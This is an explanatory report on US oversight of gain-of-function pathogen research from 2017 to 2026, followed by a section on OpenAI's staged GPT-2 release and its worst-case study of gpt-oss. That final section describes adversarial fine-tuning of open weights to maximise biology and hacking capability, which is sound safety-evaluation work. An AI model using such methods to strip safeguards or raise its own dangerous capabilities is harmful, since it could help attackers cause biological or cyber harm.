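Reviewers were to recommend against funding any project that failed even one of the eight criteria. But HHS did not set the maximum tolerable risk that Casagrande had suggested, so two careful panels could apply the third criterion to the same proposal and disagree.

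### How a proposal reached the reviewers

A proposal first went through NIH's ordinary scientific review. If reviewers noticed that it might involve an enhanced pathogen, an official recorded this in an administrative note, which did not affect the score. NIH staff then checked every proposal they were considering for funding, whether or not it had a note.

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH most involved in research on dangerous pathogens, did most of this work. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes two stages at NIAID. A programme officer identified proposals that might fall under the framework, and an internal committee then decided which to refer to HHS.

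The HHS review group drew on specialists in fields such as biosafety, security, law, ethics and public health. It examined an analysis of each project's risks and benefits, along with a plan for reducing the risks. It could then recommend funding the project, rejecting it, or funding it with changes to the experiments or extra safeguards.

The funding agency made the final decision. HHS officials told GAO that the National Security Council had determined that only the funding agency had authority to award the money and attach conditions. The agency therefore decided whether to send a proposal to the reviewers and whether to follow their advice, though it had to report its funding decision to HHS and the White House.

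### The four projects

The group reviewed four projects up to 2024, according to *Research Reviews*, a public record kept by the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). ASPR is the part of HHS that coordinated the reviews.

Two were bird flu projects that NIH had funded in 2013, before the pause interrupted them. One was on the airborne transmission of H7N9 viruses, and the other was on the transmissibility of bird flu in mammals. During the pause, NIH redirected their money to other research within the same awards. NIH referred both projects to HHS in 2018, and the group accepted them with changes intended to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. NIAID released the funds in 2019, so the restriction on these two teams outlasted the pause by more than a year. GAO later checked the award terms and found that they matched the group's recommendations, including extra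 reporting requirements.

NIH referred a third project in 2019, from a network of influenza research centres, and a fourth in 2024. ASPR states that the group found the enhanced-pathogen parts of both projects unacceptable as proposed. NIAID funded the rest of the third project but none of the fourth.

In 2023, GAO gave a different account of the third project. It reported that the group found the proposal acceptable with additional safeguards, and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen. In both accounts, NIH did not fund the enhanced-pathogen work, but they differ on whether the reviewers had rejected the proposal. HHS does not publish details of unfunded proposals, so outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right.

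On either account, the review was more than a formality, because every funded project was either changed or funded without its most dangerous parts. But the sample is very small, and it gives no information about proposals that the group never saw.

### Why NIH referred so few

Few of the paused projects were reviewed under the framework, probably in part because its definition was narrower. The pause had covered only three kinds of virus, but it included any project expected to make them more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The framework applied to any pathogen, but only if the result was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans, so a project could fall under the pause and outside the framework. NIH had stopped 21 projects and exempted 10 of them, yet only two of the paused projects reached the review group. Some of the others may have ended or changed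 by then.

Applicants could also avoid the review. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that when NIAID's committee judged that a proposal needed department-level review, the researchers could proceed with it, modify or remove the relevant work, or submit a new proposal. If many dropped the dangerous part, the framework reduced risk in a way that the number of referrals does not capture. But the number would also be low if NIAID missed proposals it should have referred.

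GAO's main criticism in 2023 concerned this second possibility. The framework covered research "reasonably anticipated" to produce or use an enhanced pathogen, but HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated." One expert told GAO that it could mean more likely than not, but that others might take it to mean certain. HHS and CDC officials agreed that more clarity would help. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, although NIAID had told its staff in its own written guidance to err on the side of inclusion.

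By September 2022, the CDC had received no requests to fund such work, and the Food and Drug Administration had funded none. The framework did not cover privately funded projects, and White House officials could not tell GAO how much of this research was privately funded.

### The test of safer alternatives

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, called the framework "a small step forward" on the day of its release but saw a flaw in the fourth criterion. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, he said that its strictness depends on how the researchers frame their question. If they ask whether one particular natural strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment can answer with certainty, so no safer method is "equally efficacious". Lipsitch added that the answer would not be very useful, because every strain in nature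 is different.

The reviewers found that neither of the two projects funded in 2019 had a feasible, safer alternative. That fits the prediction, but two cases are too few to confirm it, and readers cannot tell from the public summary how the group framed the scientific questions.

The framework's third criterion was a partial remedy, because reviewers could reject a project for offering little benefit if the answer to its question would be useless. This would work only if they assessed the answer's usefulness sceptically, and NSABB's own review had shown how hard the benefits were to estimate.

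NSABB (2023) proposed a better version of the test in a draft evaluation of the policy. Reviewers would ask whether a safer method could obtain "the relevant benefits" of the research. For example, data from natural outbreaks might be enough to choose which vaccine to prepare, even if they cannot answer the original laboratory question. Some dangerous experiments would still pass because, according to one of the reports that GAO examined in 2026, certain knowledge is available only through gain-of-function methods. The proposed wording would at least make researchers explain why they need that knowledge.

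### Ending the pause before testing the framework

Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, welcomed the department-level review but told CIDRAP that he would have preferred officials to check how well the framework worked before they lifted the pause. He wanted more detail on how reviewers would weigh risks against benefits and decide whether a laboratory was safe enough. He also suggested that funders publish their experience with the process.

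ASPR's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms*, a summary of the January document, says that NSABB would examine the HHS process after the department had applied it to paused projects. This partly answers Inglesby, since projects covered by the framework received no money for the work in question until the group had reviewed them. But that protected only against mistakes by the review group. Dangerous work could still resume without review if the definition was too narrow or NIAID referred too few projects, and critics later found the definition and the referrals to be the weakest parts of the system.

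The evaluation also came late. The January 2017 guidance had called for one within a year of adoption, but HHS did not ask NSABB to look at parts of the policy until January 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* notes that COVID-19 then disrupted the work until February 2022. The board presented its draft findings in January 2023, five years after the pause ended.

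The pandemic explains much of the delay, but the one-year target had passed before the pandemic began. Missing the target had no consequence because NIH had already lifted the pause. If the government had lifted the pause provisionally, and planned to reinstate it unless the evaluation was completed, officials would have had a stronger reason to finish on time.

### The surveillance exemption

Under the framework, a pathogen did not count as enhanced if scientists had modified it during surveillance or vaccine development and production. The vaccine exemption existed because manufacturers need strains that grow well. Inglesby objected to the surveillance exemption because the reason for making a new strain does not change how dangerous it is. He also noted serious disagreement about whether particular enhanced-pathogen projects helped surveillance programmes in practice.

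Virologists replied that wider rules could slow urgent work. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported for *The New York Times* that Seema Lakdawala, a virologist at Emory University, warned the NSABB that more regulation could interfere with tracking the bird flu that was then killing millions of chickens. In a commentary, 150 virologists argued that cumbersome rules could leave people more vulnerable to future outbreaks.

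Both concerns seem valid, and NSABB tried to accommodate them. It recommended ending the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccines and judging each project by the pathogen it might produce. It also recommended a fast review for work urgent for public health or national security. Ordinary sampling would not need department-level review because it does not enhance pathogens. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) welcomed the change but remained "seriously concerned" that the draft left out several of its most important recommendations.

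### The secrecy of the first approvals

The public learned of the first two approvals from press reports in early 2019. HHS had not announced them or described how it reached its decisions. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) complained that HHS had still not released its assessment of the risks and benefits or said who took part in the review. They argued that this was inconsistent with the January 2017 guidance, which had asked for public transparency "to the maximum extent possible".

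They wanted HHS to publish its risk assessment, including any dissenting views, before it funded an experiment. Ordinary grant reviews are confidential, but these experiments could start a pandemic if they failed, whereas a failed grant usually mostly wastes money. They also proposed that most reviewers come from outside the funding agency and its sister agencies, that state public health authorities approve each experiment, and that the NIH director or the HHS secretary sign off.

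HHS and NIH told GAO that confidentiality protected researchers' unpublished ideas and let reviewers speak candidly. Officials also said that staff had received threats because of their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research. Such threats are a serious reason to withhold names, but a weaker reason to withhold the group's reasoning. GAO concluded that HHS could publish the reviewers' areas of expertise and explain how it applied the criteria without revealing anything sensitive. NSABB thought the group had appropriate expertise, but also recommended more openness, including a summary of the main considerations behind each funding decision.

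ASPR has now published the outcomes of all four reviews, with some explanation for the two projects accepted in 2018. It still has not published the underlying risk assessments, so readers can see that the group judged the benefits sufficient but cannot check that judgement the way Klotz checked Gryphon's.

### The funding agency as gatekeeper

The January guidance had encouraged agencies to place oversight in an office that did not report to the head of the unit proposing to fund the research. HHS partly followed this advice. The review group worked through ASPR, outside NIH, but could review only what the funder referred, and every referral came from NIAID. A funder that believes in a line of research has some reason to interpret "reasonably anticipated" narrowly.

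NIAID's defenders could cite its internal committee and its instruction to include doubtful cases. GAO found shortcomings in the framework's referral standard and transparency but did not list a lack of independence as one.

The most disputed example of a funder's judgement came in 2016, while the pause was still in force. NIH was funding EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. EcoHealth reported that its partners had made hybrid SARS-related viruses, and it proposed further experiments with those hybrids and with MERS-related viruses. NIH staff had to decide whether the pause applied.

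U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reconstructs the decision from emails that the advocacy group, a critic of such research, obtained through a lawsuit. A senior NIAID scientist judged the SARS-related work "technically not covered by the pause", and several colleagues quickly agreed. One later asked whether the Wuhan laboratory needed separate safety approval, but the staff did not seek a formal assessment. NIH let the work proceed on the condition that, if a hybrid virus showed a tenfold increase in growth, EcoHealth would stop all experiments and notify the agency.

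NIH officials later defended the agency's handling of the grant, telling GAO that the bat viruses had not been shown to infect humans and so did not count as potential pandemic pathogens under the 2017 framework. They also said that nobody had anticipated that the experiments would make the viruses more virulent or transmissible in people. Peter Daszak, who then led EcoHealth, and Anthony Fauci, who led NIAID, both testified to Congress that the work was not gain-of-function research under the definition used for the pause. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, disagrees and says that the experiments clearly violated the pause.

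One of the hybrids was more infectious than the original virus in mice carrying human genes. According to U.S. Right to Know, its growth at times exceeded NIH's limit, and EcoHealth disclosed this in its fifth-year report. HHS suspended the grant in 2024, citing EcoHealth's oversight of the Wuhan work and its failure to immediately stop the experiments and report the growth. It later barred EcoHealth from federal funding. The viruses in these experiments were too genetically different from the COVID-19 virus to have given rise to it, and the origin of that virus remains unproven.

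The growth limit is a separate issue from the argument over definitions. NIH officials told GAO that they chose growth as a warning sign because they lacked data on how virulent or transmissible the new viruses were. That was sensible, and the limit was more precise than anything in the 2017 criteria. But NIH relied on the grantee to measure growth, stop the work and report the result. Such a limit gives much less protection if the agency learns about a breach only from a late progress report.

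### The scientists' case against the pause

Many virologists thought the government had waited too long to end the pause. H7N9 bird flu had infected more than 1,500 people by December 2017 and killed about 40% of them. Researchers wanted to know which genetic changes might let such a virus spread. In WNYC's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017), Fouchier said his NIH-funded work had been on hold for several years. Samuel Stanley, who chaired NSABB but was speaking for himself, feared that the pause "may have delayed vital research", with lasting effects on the field. He acknowledged that closer scrutiny could make laboratories safer.

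Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, said the uncertainty left colleagues' work in limbo and that a great deal of time was spent justifying research. Some scientists also wondered whether the experiments would move to laboratories abroad that did not depend on US money. If so, American researchers would have lost their projects, and the pause would have reduced global risk less than it appeared to.

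It is hard to tell how much useful knowledge the pause prevented. The scientists named stalled projects, but nobody could show what those projects would have found. Eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 report mostly agreed that this kind of research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. One supporter said it had helped researchers grow the COVID-19 virus quickly enough to test a vaccine. An opponent replied that scientists develop vaccines against threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a mutation identified in a laboratory will ever arise naturally.

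The eight were not a representative sample, but their disagreement suggests why the harm done by the pause is hard to measure. If the benefits of basic research arrive years later and through other people's work, a three-year delay could do a great deal of harm without leaving clear evidence of it. The people deciding how long to keep a restriction would then hear specific warnings about accidents but only general complaints about lost knowledge.

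### The 2023 recommendations

In its evaluation, NSABB also found the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen too narrow, because it could miss viruses that were dangerous without being both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The board proposed reviewing work expected to make any pathogen at least moderately transmissible, moderately virulent, or both, if the result was also likely to pose a severe threat to public health or national security. It wanted universities and investigators to help identify such work, and it wanted equivalent oversight of privately funded research and of foreign laboratories receiving US money.

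The board approved its report unanimously on January 27, 2023. NIH's *Statement on the Final Report of the National Science Advisory Board* (2023) records that the final version went to the HHS secretary that March. In January 2023, GAO also recommended that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" and publish more about its reviews. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and by December 2025 it had not implemented either recommendation. By then, the White House had issued a replacement policy in May 2024, and a new president had ordered the research suspended again.

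## The second suspension of gain-of-function research, 2025 to 2026

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. It combined the rules on enhanced pathogens with those on "dual-use research of concern", meaning biological research that someone could readily misuse. Research institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime.

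The White House's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". In it, the White House accuses the previous administration of overseeing such work too loosely and of funding research in China and other countries where the government could not expect safe practices. The suspension would last "at least until the completion of the policy" that was to replace the 2024 one. Like the 2014 pause, it had a procedural exit condition, but the timetable was four months instead of nine.

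Agency heads could make exceptions if they reported them to OSTP, but NIH said in its *Implementation Update* (2025), dated June 18, that it would accept no requests for them. Many projects had received exceptions during the 2014 pause. NIH would terminate support for dangerous gain-of-function work by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for all other such work. It also worded the exit condition differently, so that finishing the policy document would no longer be enough to end the suspension, which would last at least until "implementation of the new policy".

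### The projects that NIH stopped

In July 2025, NIH suspended about 40 projects, roughly half of them on tuberculosis. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) gives the total as 40. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, puts it at more than 40 and counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards. The tuberculosis count is the group's own and is higher than earlier press tallies, so the share is approximate.

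It is odd that tuberculosis dominates the list, because it already kills more than a million people a year and the dispute over gain-of-function research had mostly been about viruses that might start a new pandemic. NIH had flagged twelve of the tuberculosis awards because the order's definition covers work that makes a pathogen resistant to treatment. According to Treatment Action Group, most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and some were meant to weaken it.

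NIH and its critics disagree about how these studies got onto the list. Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers had considered safe. In an explanation reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH says NIAID staff were supposed to identify every project that might fall under the definition, but they "inappropriately made an assessment" of which ones did and shortened the list. NIH says Memoli therefore ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

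A broad initial suspension is defensible if someone will soon sort the harmless projects from the dangerous ones, because a mistaken suspension then delays a project by a few months. It is much harder to defend when there is no firm date for the sorting. In July 2026, more than a year after the order, an NIH notice still described the flagged research as paused. Memoli had listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

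Critics of gain-of-function research complained that the list included too few of the projects that mattered most. Britschgi reports that it contained almost no virology. Richard Ebright, the Rutgers biologist who had accused EcoHealth of violating the first pause, said that dozens of continuing projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the new definition. He accused the officials responsible for virology of deliberately failing to report them. The accusation about motive is unproven, but the list suggests that NIH applied the definition very unevenly. NIH stopped tuberculosis work that few people had worried about and apparently allowed much of the virology that the 2014 pause was written for to continue.

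The suspensions also alarmed laboratory safety groups. The American Society for Microbiology wrote to NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, on behalf of 40 science, biosafety and biosecurity organisations to warn that the suspensions were hampering the development of treatments and diagnostics (ASM, 2025).

### Missed deadlines

OSTP did not issue a new policy by its 120-day deadline, September 2, 2025. It had also missed an early-August deadline for revised rules on screening orders of synthetic DNA. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts of the gain-of-function policy as an NIH contractor until August, told Britschgi that there was no practical reason for the delay. He said officials were arguing over how much of the process the public would see and whether agencies could bypass it on national security grounds. OSTP did not respond to Britschgi's questions.

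The government took 441 days to issue a policy, which was dated July 20, 2026, and released on July 28. Missing the deadline had no consequences for OSTP because the suspension continued automatically, but it kept researchers from resuming their projects. The government could have let suspended projects resume on a fixed date unless an official renewed the suspension and gave reasons. That rule would have been reasonable for projects that NIH's own reviewers considered safe. It would have been reckless for the most dangerous experiments, since work could have restarted merely because an office was slow.

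### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) begins from seven outcomes, which it takes almost unchanged from the executive order:

1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity to it or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
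4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Research is "dangerous gain-of-function" if it seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk" of achieving one of these outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. Federal agencies may not fund it, and the policy provides no waiver. Under the policy, some research should not be undertaken "in any circumstance". The government also bars funding for life-science research in countries of concern, or by listed institutions and individuals abroad.

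A second class, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes and could have the same kind of consequences. Agencies may fund it after a case-by-case review. Whether an agency may fund a project can therefore depend on whether reviewers see a substantial risk or only a possibility, but the policy does not define "substantial risk". It does define "has the potential" to mean that experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which is clearer than the 2017 phrase "reasonably anticipated".

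The definition is also far wider than the 2017 one. A pathogen no longer has to be likely to spread widely among people and cause serious illness, and harm to agriculture or the economy can count. The policy cites a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system as an example of a significant consequence, but it sets no threshold in cases, deaths or dollars.

The new policy prohibits a class of research in advance, which NSABB had declined to do in 2016, but someone still has to read a project's scientific details to decide whether it belongs to the class. That decision also takes benefits into account, because a footnote calls for weighing a study's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm.

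### How the review is supposed to work

Scientists applying for federal money must first state in writing whether their project meets either definition. If it might, they carry out an initial risk-benefit analysis with a committee of at least five experts at their institution. If an agency is considering funding the project, the scientists then prepare a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The agency sends these to a single Independent Third-Party Review Body for the whole government, which makes a recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable".

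The HHS group that reviewed four projects under the 2017 framework could approve the creation of an enhanced pathogen if it judged that the benefits justified the risks. The new body must instead make sure that a project does not meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, and the risk plan must include changes to the experiments that keep the project outside that definition.

After consulting OSTP and the national security adviser, an agency head can request an expedited review, which should take no more than 30 days. The potential benefits must exceed the potential risks, and the research must either respond to a declared health or agricultural emergency or be critical to national security.

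Several provisions address the old complaint that funders decided which projects the reviewers saw. The body may randomly audit up to 25% of scientists' statements that their work is not covered. It must provide the names of its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, although the policy does not require the names to be public.

The body must also report publicly each year on its recommendations. HHS published much less about the reviews under the 2017 framework, at least at first.

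The body has limited independence because the funding agencies set it up, its members include government officials, and its advice does not bind the agency that awards the money. The 25% audit figure is also a maximum, so an audit could cover as little as 1%.

Privately funded research remains mostly outside the policy. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must report their privately funded gain-of-function work each year, while others are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar controls. The executive order had called for a strategy on non-federal research by November 1, 2025. According to the July 2026 policy, a working group will explore the options, and stopping all such work would require legislation.

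The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a listed country, institution or individual. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify such an agent in the laboratory. OSTP is to convene a group to monitor developments involving both biology and AI, but the policy gives that group no power to stop anything.

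### When the suspension ends

Under the U.S. Government's policy, the suspension remains in force until two procedural conditions are met: agencies have issued their implementation guidance, and the review body and its procedures exist. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice released with the policy, confirms that the suspension "will be lifted" as soon as both steps are complete. Agencies can then process the projects flagged as potential cases.

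The deadlines are less clear. The policy gives agencies 90 days, until October 18, 2026, to set up the review body. It gives them 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance to research institutions, but its opening section allows each agency 180 days, until January 16, 2027, to issue its own implementation guidance. NIH's notice mentions only the 120-day deadline for guidance. On NIH's reading the guidance was late by December 2026, but under the 180-day deadline it was not due for another six weeks.

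It is unclear whether either step had happened by December 5, 2026, because no announcement of either has been found. The guidance was still unreleased in September, when the CITI Program's *Understanding the New USG Policy for High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) advertised a September 28 webinar as taking place before the guidance came out. According to Harvard Medical School, NIH published guidance on synthetic DNA screening on November 13, but that guidance belongs to a separate policy.

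In 2017, an agency could end its pause by adopting a review process. The 2026 condition is somewhat stricter because the review body has to exist and institutions should know what to send it. It still does not require the body to have reviewed any projects, or anyone to have shown that the research has become safer. The larger difference is that lifting the 2014 pause made every paused project eligible for funding again, subject to review if the framework covered it, whereas lifting this suspension will do so only for projects outside the prohibited class. For the rest, a ban will replace the suspension, with no exit condition beyond a general review of the policy at least every four years.

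### The government's case and its critics

ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* describes the prohibited work as posing the highest risks to society "without commensurate benefits". Bhattacharya had already said, when Trump signed the order, that the research "does not protect us from pandemics". The policy still allows for vaccines, other medical countermeasures and international collaboration.

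The history of the first pause partly supports this argument. Neither Gryphon nor NSABB could estimate the benefits of the research, and a prohibition avoids having to estimate them for every proposal. But without that evidence, it is also hard to show that the benefits are too small, and the policy contains no new estimate of them.

Marc Lipsitch, now at Stanford, has long wanted stricter controls and cautiously supported the 2025 order. He said that the ways officials might implement the new policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The 2025 suspensions had already shown how one definition could produce both errors. The policy's effect will depend largely on the guidance and on how the review body interprets "substantial risk" in its first cases.

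Other scientists expect the strict reading to prevail. Gigi Gronvall told the same reporters she thought the policy was intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious diseases. ASM said shutting down research in the broadly defined categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead. Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant, asked in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members.

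The penalties could plausibly have a chilling effect. A scientist who fails to recognise and report unexpected dangerous gain-of-function research can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Scientists who are unsure about a project can avoid that risk by choosing a different one, as many did during the 2014 pause, when the definition was narrower. The review body's annual reports will not include these decisions because they will cover only proposals that reach it.

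## Releasing model weights: GPT-2 and gpt-oss

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. Lifting a funding pause is reversible, which is why the US government could suspend gain-of-function funding again in 2025. OpenAI explained two of its weight releases in unusual detail. In 2019, it published GPT-2 as four models of increasing size over nine months and watched what happened. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, it tried to estimate the worst that an attacker could do with it.

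### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the model could continue a short prompt with several coherent paragraphs. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI described the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Better language models and their implications* but released only a much smaller version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse and spam.

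OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months but did not say what would persuade it to publish the rest. That summer, MIT Technology Review reported that the plan for a staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps and makes a decision at each one, had come only in May.

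| 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | A first report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2 text and the final report |

(OpenAI's early posts give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

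OpenAI could not undo a release, but it could still stop before releasing the next size. In August, it said it planned to release the full model in a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. It did not say how bad the findings or the misuse would have to be.

### The evidence gathered between releases

OpenAI monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that users had discussed misusing GPT-2, and a few had announced plans, but nobody seemed to be writing the code to do it. The discussion had declined by mid-May. The team acknowledged that it could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals this way. The monitoring also covered a period when the public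 had only the smaller models, so it was indirect evidence about the largest one.

Four research institutions studied the larger GPT-2 models before their public release, much as selected partners received Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In an early study, 72% of one group of readers found stories hand-picked for quality credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI said in August that such results made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models.

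Kreps and McCain then removed the human editor. They showed automatically generated stories from the three larger models to 200 people per model, and combined ratings of believability, accuracy and clarity into a score from 1 to 10. The mean was 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant, but the full model's best stories scored higher, which matters because a propagandist can discard the bad ones. The study covered a very narrow range of subjects because all the stories began from the first sentence of a single article about a seized North Korean ship.

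OpenAI wrote in November that the small increase over the 774-million-parameter model made it "more inclined" to release the full one. OpenAI had released the 774-million model three months earlier, and using it as the baseline made the full model look safer. The full model added 0.19 points over that model, compared with 0.84 over the 355-million model.

Research on detection was less encouraging. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate in real use, because platforms handle so much text. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human-written posts would flag 50,000 in every million. OpenAI's best detector identified text from the full model about 95% of the time, which the company said was too low for the detector to be used alone. Text from larger models was also harder to detect. With the models' default settings, a simple classifier's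 accuracy fell from 88% for the smallest model to 74% for the largest.

Another partner, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. This was clear evidence that misuse was feasible, but not that anyone was attempting it.

OpenAI released the full model anyway. It cited the small increase in credibility, the absence of strong evidence of misuse, and the value of the weights for research on detection. Solaiman and colleagues added that people had found good uses for the smaller models, such as correcting grammar and completing code. These were reasonable grounds for release, but the results on detection and propaganda were reasons to wait. OpenAI had no rule for weighing the two, so a different team could have decided to wait on the same evidence.

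### Was the delay worth anything?

Many researchers thought from the start that OpenAI had overstated the danger of GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, wrote that academic language researchers had reacted largely negatively, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. EFF, a digital-rights group, criticized OpenAI for showing the full model to journalists but not to academics, and for publishing a list of risks without rigorously assessing them.

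The lack of visible misuse is consistent with the sceptics' view but cannot prove it, because the model was not yet public. Jack Clark, who had worked on the release, later made a concession about timing. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his comparison with financial markets, where people can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

A separate objection was that others could build the model themselves. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Later that month, a team at Brown University published a full-size version. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported that two master's students with no experience in language modelling had reproduced many of the original results, using computing time worth about $50,000. They thought publishing the model would help people defend against generated text, and argued that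 delaying release protects nobody if so many others could replicate it.

That argument is too strong for the first six months. A government could easily find $50,000 and two good students, but most spammers would not have bothered. Solaiman and colleagues expected the staged release to affect mainly such low- and medium-skilled actors. Once the Brown team had published its weights, a spammer no longer needed to train anything, and OpenAI's remaining delay could protect people only if the copy was worse than the original, and only by as much as it was worse. Gokaslan and colleagues measured the copy's performance and found it about as good on most datasets.

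OpenAI's better defence was that it wanted to establish a release practice for more dangerous models. It had said in February that AI researchers would eventually need norms about what to publish. By November others had released larger language models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give researchers "a test case of a full staged release process". The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* had defended withholding the model on similar grounds and argued that paying attention to misuse was the only sustainable path for AI research.

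A few other developers also withheld models. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of GROVER, a similar model, while they studied its risks. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had built a replica of GPT-2, intended to publish it but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In *Addendum*, a post about the replica, he noted that it performed significantly worse than the original and invited readers to argue with his decision. But the Brown team weighed the same considerations and published its replica, and one release was enough to make such a model publicly available.

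EFF had doubted that one organisation could objectively judge the effects of its own work. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later suggested that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how staging failed for Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022. The company offered it as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days.

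The GPT-2 release was useful practice for the procedure but a poor test of whether the procedure could stop a release, because OpenAI never said what result would have made it withhold the full model.

### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company could not add safeguards or revoke access after release.

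An attacker can alter an open-weight model after downloading it. For this reason, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers cannot adequately estimate harm by measuring how frequently a model refuses dangerous requests, as they had often done. OpenAI therefore made and tested private versions of gpt-oss-120b that were meant to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. It assumed an attacker who was technically skilled and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

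OpenAI used two standards, its own threshold for "High" capability and the performance of open models that anyone could already download. In biology, a model has "High" capability if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, the strengthened version scored one point higher than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on one of the company's four main tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had previously judged o3 below High. In cybersecurity, the strengthened version scored below o3 on every test. Neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even when strengthened.

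SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the strengthened model scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, then a leading open model. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already openly available, without significantly advancing it.

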